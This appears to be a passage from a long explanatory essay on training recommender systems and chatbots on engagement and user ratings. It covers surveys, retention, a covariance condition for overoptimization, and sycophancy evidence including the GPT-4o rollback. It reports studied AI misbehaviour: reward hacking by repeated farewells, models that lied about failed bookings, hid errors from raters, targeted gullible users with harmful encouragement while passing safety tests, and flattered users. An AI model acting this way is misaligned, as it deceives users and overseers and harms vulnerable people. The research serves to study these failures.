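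In a study by Bursztyn and colleagues, TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to stop using the app, and Instagram users wanted $47. When the offer instead covered all participating students on their campus, including themselves, users would pay an average of $24 to be rid of TikTok and $6 to be rid of Instagram. Students who did not use the apps would pay even more. The researchers call a product a trap when people feel pressured to use it because others do, even though they would prefer that it did not exist. Fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using an app they wished did not exist, and 76% of such Instagram users named it as their main reason. When asked the same questions about a maps app, only 5% of students wanted to live without it.

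The estimated size of the trap depends on the question asked. Based on offers of money, an estimated 60% of TikTok users would rather have the app gone from campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. College students are also unusually exposed to what their friends do online. Even so, the experiment identifies a harm that ratings of individual posts could not detect, because staying on the app makes sense for each student as long as the others stay.

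This kind of trap is probably weaker for private conversations with a chatbot, because they do not leave anyone else out. It could still arise where people compete. For instance, students who would rather write their own essays might use a chatbot because they expect their classmates to.

### Adding surveys to the ranking

Many platforms have tried to correct for the faults of engagement by surveying users. They ask a small random sample of users about a post, such as whether it was worth their time. They then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer and add the prediction to the ranking score, much as a reward model extends the judgments of a few raters to millions of outputs. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using such surveys.

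Predictions of people's survey answers are usually rough. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Wording also matters, since "worth your time" is a low standard that most posts meet, and people tend to choose the top two points of a five-point scale. Still, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

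Platforms worry that such changes will reduce engagement. The clearest evidence comes from quality scores, which rate a post itself, regardless of who is reading it. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that its software classified as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, viewing time was down by 0.5%, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to release it, and at that point both tests would have favored the lower-quality feed.

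Platforms have had much less success in improving people's lives outside the app, as far as anyone can measure. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change meant to favor "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group who had gone without it for six months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They warn against concluding that platforms have no effect, since an experiment that alters one reader's feed doesn't measure how publishers change what they post. Averages may also hide effects on a small group. Diet videos, for example, may harm people with eating disorders even if they are harmless to most viewers.

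### Training chatbots on what users do

Unlike a recommender system, which can only choose among existing posts, a language model can write whatever its training rewards. In 2023 researchers at Chai, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, trained a reward model on signals from users' behavior. Their chatbot drafted several replies to each message and sent the one that scored highest. They measured success by conversation length and retention, which rose by up to 70% and by more than 30% respectively in tests on groups of 10,000 new users. The chatbot used GPT-J, a language model that was small even then.

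Han and colleagues at Meta used a far more capable model in their more recent work on heart reactions, which they call reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF). They wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Hearts best met the last condition because they predicted whether new users would stay active better than thumbs-up did, while a thumbs-down predicted that users would become less active. People who like a chatbot both send hearts and come back, so this correlation does not establish that an answer written to attract a heart will bring anyone back.

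Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues then compared three versions with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but different weights for hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3). The 28% rise in hearts and the 16% fall in helpfulness came from the version with a hearts weight of 0.3. With a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. Hearts are so rare that even the 28% rise amounts to about one extra heart per 3,600 messages.

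The most heavily trained version also began saying goodbye too often. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its developers did not intend. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant exchange, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. After training, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and got a new farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one printed example, a user says they are unhappy, and the original answer ends by asking what is on their mind. The answer the reward model scored higher omits that question and offers encouragement and a list of resources.

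Chai and Meta both learned from users' behavior, but Chai's training lengthened conversations, while Meta's led the model to end them early. "Engagement" therefore covers targets that can have opposite effects. A developer who rewarded conversation length would probably see more follow-up questions, and might mistake them for curiosity about the user. Han and colleagues would like to try retention and trust next, among other signals, but they note that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model.

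### What developers say about engagement

The largest developers say they do not want to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it repeated that it does not optimize for time spent. The following month, Anthropic promised to keep advertisements out of its chatbot, Claude. It argued that they would create an incentive to increase how long people talk to Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be short.

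Journalists have described stronger commercial pressure inside the companies. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that in OpenAI's tests, users were more likely to return daily to a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. The company released that version in April 2025 and soon withdrew it because of the flattery. According to the same report, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the company faced intense competition, and one of its goals was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training chatbots to send users unprompted follow-up messages, partly to improve retention.

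A target for daily users does not strictly contradict what OpenAI had published, because it concerns how many people return, not how long they stay. But it turns retention from a sign of usefulness into a goal, which a company can reach without making the product more useful. A business goal does not prove that anyone used retention as a reward in training, and the companies publish too little about their training data to show whether anyone did.

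Some of the developers' own researchers are more critical of current practice. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) argues that training on immediate satisfaction rewards relief, comfort and saved effort because users feel these at once, but does not account for effects that build up over months, such as fading skills or emotional dependence. The paper does not claim that training is the only cause, and its evidence comes from a review of other people's studies.

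### Is coming back a sign of real value?

Engagement partly reflects what users want. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that people with feeds ranked by engagement consistently stay with a platform longer than people with chronological feeds. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, they spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Some of that drop must be because the ranked feed was better at finding things they wanted to see. Even in the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall.

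Retention also has an advantage over clicks and viewing time because, in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self can prolong a session but only the reflective self opens the app. If sessions grow longer while fewer people come back, the platform can suspect that its content has become harder to stop using but less worthwhile. On this view, a person who has used a chatbot every week for a year has had many chances to judge it and has repeatedly decided that it was worth using.

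Research at Meta makes that argument less convincing. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries right after they saw a video. Some users said how likely they were to return for more posts like it, and others said whether it had been worth their time. A model with detailed data on each user's behavior could predict with 78% accuracy whether they would return the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, but the answer about whether the video was worth their time made no difference. If people came back because they found their time well spent, one would expect the second answer to help at least a little. Next-day return is a short-term measure, though, and a relation might appear over months.

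Bakhshi and colleagues also adjusted the platform's ranking using predicted answers to a survey question about returning. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by only about 0.03%, while the amount of content users reported fell by about 1.4%. A better engagement target can thus reduce some bad experiences, but it is still an engagement target, because respondents forecast their own behavior rather than judge whether it does them good.

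The Facebook trial gives the strongest reason to doubt retention as a guide to wellbeing. After four weeks without Facebook, people used it less and valued it less than before. That should not have happened if they had been returning because they had judged its value correctly, so part of their earlier use was apparently habit. The campus experiment suggests that people may also return to something they would pay to abolish. Retention is probably a better guide than clicks, but over any period it counts satisfied and habitual users alike. Statistical methods that estimate late outcomes from early signals would have the same problem if retention were the late outcome.

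Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding a break to a feed, which gives users a chance to reflect and leave. People who are still interested will carry on, and people who were staying only on impulse will tend to stop, so the break can help to tell the two groups apart. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. If many users stop talking when they see one, the length of their conversations was poor evidence that they wanted to continue.

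## When does training on ratings make users worse off?

Hearts, clicks and return visits all carry some information about what users value. Whether training a model to earn more of them helps users depends on how strongly the developer optimizes, because ratings that reflect what users value in the model's ordinary answers may no longer do so in the answers it gives after training.

### The covariance condition

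Suppose each possible answer y to a prompt has a rating r(y) and also a welfare value w(y), meaning how much good it does the user. Training uses only the rating. As before, the ideal fine-tuned model gives each answer with probability proportional to π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β). If λ stands for 1/β, then λ = 0 gives the starting model π0 and a larger λ means stronger optimization. The user's expected welfare is

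W(λ) = Σ π0(y)·exp(λr(y))·w(y) / Σ π0(y)·exp(λr(y))

Differentiating with respect to λ multiplies each exponential term by r(y), and the quotient rule then gives

dW/dλ = E[r·w] − E[r]·E[w] = Cov(r, w)

The averages are taken over the answers the model gives at the current λ. More optimization helps users while the covariance is positive, meaning that answers with above-average ratings tend to do users more good than average. It harms users once the covariance turns negative. Putting r in place of w turns the covariance into the variance of the ratings, which is never negative, so more optimization never lowers the expected rating. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* for a system that drafts several answers and picks one according to its score.

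An example with three kinds of answer shows the reversal. Dull answers score 0 on both rating and welfare, useful answers score 1 on both, and flattering answers score 2 on rating but −1 on welfare. The starting model gives dull answers 50% of the time, useful ones 45% and flattering ones 5%.

| λ | Dull | Useful | Flattering | Expected rating | Expected welfare | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
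| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 54% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 24% | 58% | 18% | 0.94 | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 8% | 51% | 42% | 1.34 | 0.09 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 2% | 30% | 68% | 1.66 | −0.37 | −0.43 |

At first, optimization mostly replaces dull answers with useful ones, and welfare rises. It peaks when λ is about 0.56. By then dull answers are becoming rare, and further optimization increasingly replaces useful answers with flattering ones, which get higher ratings but harm users. Once λ passes about 1.05, users are worse off than they were with the starting model.

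In this example, ratings and welfare have a correlation of about 0.38 among the starting model's answers, so a developer who checked the ratings before training would have found nothing wrong. A good average correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that optimization is safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a definition under which a reward is "hackable" if it correlates with the true goal among the starting model's answers, but the model that maximizes it does worse than the starting model. The example fits this definition because a fully optimized model would only flatter.

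Ratings can make users worse off even if they are wrong only for a small share of top-rated answers. Khalaf and colleagues had a model write 60,000 answers to one prompt and scored them correctly, except that among the top-scoring 5% a higher score meant lower quality. When the system drafted about 50 answers, a rule that sometimes passed over the highest-scoring one gave about 10% better quality than always choosing it. They also describe cases where quality only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises as selection for high scores gets stronger, so early gains aren't always followed by a decline.

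### When a reward model is pushed too far

Researchers have studied this rise and fall mostly in reward models, which predict ratings imperfectly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores. The score from the larger model rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

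For a system that picks the best of n answers, a simple curve fits the larger model's score:

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the score follows a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

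A decline in true quality requires rating errors that are systematic, or rare but very large. If a rating were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses by rating would always raise true quality, though by less than it raised the ratings. If the noise varied as much as true quality, true quality would rise half as much as the ratings.

More data reduces the problem slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the raters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

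√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. The divergence that the data can support therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Leaving constants aside, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a tenth.

All these experiments compare one predictor of ratings with a better one, and none measured wellbeing. More data can bring a reward model closer to its raters' judgments, but it can't correct those judgments. In the example with three kinds of answer, the ratings accurately reflect people's preference for the flattering answers.

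Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested public reward models for this bias. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each, had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of generated replies. Agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model had favored it and less common on the others, as the covariance condition implies. Their theory also predicts little change when the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, because there are then few agreeing replies for optimization to amplify.

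### Harm aimed at a few users

The covariance condition applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt often contains information about the person who wrote it. Ratings can track wellbeing well for most users but poorly for a few, and a model that can use prompts to tell these users apart can learn to treat them differently.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had language models play the users and rate its answers. In each round, they trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, then collected new ones. In the first experiments, all users were "gameable", meaning harmful answers could win their approval.

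The model learned a different kind of bad behavior in each setting:

- In the booking setting, the user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea in the first place.
- In the advice setting, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
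- In the political setting, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.
- In the therapy setting, users wanted support for behavior such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage it.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had behaved well in almost every setting.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users rate sensibly. Only 2% remained gameable, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model still learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The same happened when the descriptions contained clues other than gullibility. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

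The researchers tried to prevent the harm by adding conversations from two public safety datasets to the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they reduced the harmful behavior only a little, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The model probably learned from the safety data to behave well in other conversations, but still learned to give gameable users harmful answers because those answers received high ratings.

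Filtering out harmful conversations worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, an AI judge stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of traveling instead, which the judge was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway after training on the borderline ones that remained. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful answers as good for the user. A model's stated concern for a user's wellbeing is therefore weak evidence that its answers are good for that user.

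The experiments show what training can teach a model, but they don't measure how many real people rate answers this way. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, and they did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They found similar harm in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading systems.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examined when such targeting occurs. It trained models for user satisfaction on a mixed population without showing them each user's type. The models became more likely to endorse everyone, including users who had behaved badly and users who explicitly asked not to be validated. They could still tell which users were at fault, but their standard for endorsing any user had dropped. When the models could see the user's type, the targeting returned. Hiding user traits may therefore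 spread the harm across users instead of preventing it, while features such as chatbot memory could make targeting easier.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) revisited the advice and political settings with both gameable and non-gameable users. It found that earlier safety training can make harmful behavior more or less likely, depending on the setting's design, so a developer can't assume that a safe starting model will stay safe under this kind of training.

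### Raters who see only part of what happened

The booking experiment worked because users couldn't see the error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of such cases. In its model, a rater sees part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest and rates the result they believe they got. With enough comparisons, RLHF then produces whatever behavior looks best to the rater.

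One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 points to the user and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. If the rater sees an error, the rating is −5. If the rater sees no error and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it left the computer alone, the rating is −0.5. Hiding the error raises the rating by 4.5 points, but the user has the same failed installation.

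Lang and colleagues proved that when RLHF favors a behavior other than the best one, that behavior has at least one of two faults. With deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the result more than they would under the best behavior. With overjustification, the system does so much to show its work that the result gets worse, as when an assistant prints a long log the user didn't want to prove that an installation succeeded. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

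Training can partly correct for what raters can't see if the developer knows what they believe about it. In three of four small simulations, a method that used this knowledge found the best behavior when ordinary RLHF didn't. In the fourth, the ratings fit a goal that penalized hiding errors and one that didn't equally well. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to know than simulated ones.

Advice poses a similar problem even when the rater can read the entire conversation, because its effects come later. One proposed remedy is hindsight feedback, in which the rater sees real or simulated consequences of the advice before rating it.

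### What limits the damage

Developers rarely optimize for a single rating, and a second objective can change which answers score highest. In the three-answer example, subtracting 1.5 points from flattering answers would lower their rating to 0.5, below that of useful answers. At λ = 3, expected welfare would then be 0.90 instead of −0.37. Subtracting only half a point would delay the decline in welfare but not prevent it, because flattering answers would still have the highest rating.

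Shapira and colleagues calculate how large a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs must be to keep training from making a model more sycophantic. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they warn that training might exploit the detector's mistakes as well. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a model against a set of plausible rewards, so that it can't rely on the flaws of any one of them.

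At Meta, Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, but the helpfulness score fell as they gave hearts more weight. This would be expected if the correlation reversed under optimization, although they attribute the trade-off to hearts, helpfulness and safety sharing a limited amount of optimization. Trying several weights helped them limit the problem. With the lower weight on hearts, the share of answers containing "bye" still rose to 2.0%, but they did not see the repeated farewells. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness.

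The effect of training on ratings also depends on which answers people compare. Earlier work had found that when users disagree, RLHF can in theory fall far short of the best achievable average benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that the worst losses arise when the answers in the preference data differ from those the starting model gives. When the two match, RLHF does about as well as any method could in the setting studied. Collecting fresh comparisons of the model's own answers should therefore help with disagreement between users, but the result doesn't cover cases where a user prefers an answer that is bad for them.

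The penalty for diverging from the starting model limits the damage by keeping λ small. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping, or ending training before the reward model's errors dominate. The penalty affected how far training went, but the larger model's score at any given divergence was the same with or without it.

A limit on average divergence also does little to protect a small group of users. Raising the probability of a harmful answer from 5% to 100% adds ln 20, or about 3 nats, of divergence on the prompts where it happens. If those prompts make up 2% of the total, the average rises by only 0.06 nats.

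To choose the right penalty or stopping point, a developer needs some measure besides the reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising score as a sign of overoptimization when results on an independent assessment fall, though it notes that a model may exploit a flaw from the start or without lowering quality. Khalaf and colleagues find the best stopping point from a sample of answers that have both a reward and an independent score, and they suggest that a stronger AI judge could supply the independent score. Such a judge may be good enough for facts or code, but a score for a user's wellbeing may take weeks to collect, and a developer can't detect a decline from ratings in the meantime. In the three-answer example, the expected rating climbs from 0.74 to 0.94 just as welfare passes its peak.

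## Why do people rate sycophantic answers highly, and what do those answers do to them?

Researchers have tested the three-answer example's assumption that people rate flattery highly, using existing preference data, feedback from chatbot users and experiments. People tend to favor answers that agree with them, but how strongly depends on the rater and the topic of the conversation.

### Agreement in preference data

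The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

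To test whether human judgments reward sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. No single feature moved an answer's chance of being chosen more than about six percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen.

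People may also choose a sycophantic answer because they don't know the facts and the answer convinces them. In another test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and one that explained the error. The crowdworkers judged on behalf of an imagined user and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Vanity can't explain why they sometimes chose the sycophantic answer, since it wasn't flattering them. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

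Optimizing for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to fit its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. The model was sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimization can amplify a bias towards agreement but can't create one.

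Counting agreement has a flaw as a measure of sycophancy, because a model should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, corrected for this at Meta. They used an AI grader that first judges whether the user's claim is valid and then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time. The researchers applied it to three public datasets of human choices:

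| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree. When annotators did prefer the answer that agreed more, much of that preference was reasonable because the user had made a valid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

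But the exceptions matter for advice. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, visitors to Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Arena visitors' preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for minor claims to 16.3 for serious ones, while the preference in HH-RLHF shrank.

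Of the three groups, the Arena visitors are most like users pressing a thumbs-up button, because they judge answers to their own prompts and choose what they personally like. Their votes lend some support to having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the rater's role may explain only part of the gap.

### The GPT-4o update

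In April 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, partly on judgments of this kind. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The update, which reached everyone by April 25, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains with several reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each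 change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before release, the update generally scored well on standard sets of prompts, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

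OpenAI's A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. These tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well on all of these. The hands-on testers gave the only independent evidence, and it was too vague to outweigh the rest.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain models early. In its first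 account, the company had promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. That would cover a longer period than a thumbs-up does, but it would still measure satisfaction rather than wellbeing.

The episode is good evidence that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed product, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not, in either account, compare the update with an otherwise identical version trained without those ratings.

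OpenAI also noted that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect when they placed a profile of the user directly before the question. Without any further training, 14 models became more likely to agree when they should have objected, by 7 percentage points on average. The researchers also trained a small model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with rubrics that de-emphasized those values. They had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. A developer could therefore stop using human ratings and still produce a sycophantic model.

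### Advice about a quarrel

Preference data can show which answers people choose, but not how those answers affect them afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They focused on what they call social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can be sycophantic in this sense even when it contradicts what the user wrote, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

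They first gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers three sets of prompts. An AI judge counted how often the models explicitly endorsed the user's action, leaving out answers that took no clear position:

- On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so 48 percentage points more often on average, or about 87% of the time.
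- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the community had decided in every case that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as lying to an employer or forging a signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

In one of the Reddit cases, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply was that the lack of cans meant visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of cans unfortunate.

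News outlets reported the study's headline figure in different units. Lee (2026) notes in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?") that English-language outlets wrote that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, while some Korean outlets wrote 49 percentage points. The paper uses the first wording, but its chart labels each model's bar with the difference from the human rate of 39%, so the unit must be percentage points. A 49% increase over the human rate would put the models at only 58%, whereas they endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

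The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones are probably less sycophantic. Lee cites an August 2026 analysis in which 17 models reversed their position 5% to 56% of the time to suit a user's stated preference. More capable models did so less often. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that it had cut its models' sycophancy scores by 70 to 85% from the previous generation.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The community had found the writer at fault in each. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or took the community's view. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-round chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often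 as leading commercial systems did.

Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior. The table gives the difference between those who had received sycophantic advice and those who had not:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
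| Imagined dilemma, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, with varied source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three, probably because people have more settled opinions about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. But even there the change was half a point on a seven-point scale, which is noticeable after one conversation. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received non-sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

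Participants nevertheless preferred the advice that had this effect. They rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6 to 9% more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. The sycophantic model would therefore have scored higher on immediate ratings, trust surveys and retention measures.

People probably rate sycophantic answers highly in part because they enjoy thinking well of themselves. Cheng and colleagues draw on work in economics that treats a good opinion of oneself as something people value for its own sake. A person who reads that they behaved well gets this benefit immediately, without giving anything up. But participants didn't seem to think they were being complimented. To someone in a quarrel, an answer that confirms their own account can seem accurate, and participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective",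 "fair" or "honest". The more objective they found the source, the more its advice affected them.

This would also explain why two obvious remedies failed. Making the answer sound cool and machine-like did not reduce its effect on participants' judgments. Neither did telling them that it came from an AI, although they trusted it less than when they were told it came from a human. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and that omission may do more harm than any praise.

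The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues considered one but found that people often read neutral answers as mild approval. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference came from the sycophantic model making people more stubborn and how much came from the critical one making them more contrite. The study also measured intentions after a single exchange, not whether anyone apologized. Longer studies, including one that followed users of sycophantic chatbots for three weeks, can test whether such effects last.

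Willingness to apologize is also an imperfect measure of the user's own wellbeing. An apology mainly benefits the other person, although someone who loses a friend over an avoidable quarrel is usually worse off too. In the imagined dilemmas, most outsiders thought the situation called for an apology. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for.

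For some people, reassurance is the right answer. Lee gives the example of somebody in an abusive relationship who suspects that they are to blame and needs to hear that they are not. An expert interviewed for TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* says that validation can help people accept their pain but becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behavior. Training a model simply to agree less would protect people from that encouragement but fail those who need reassurance. To serve both groups, a model would need to distinguish between them, usually from only the user's account.

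### Liking an answer and learning from it

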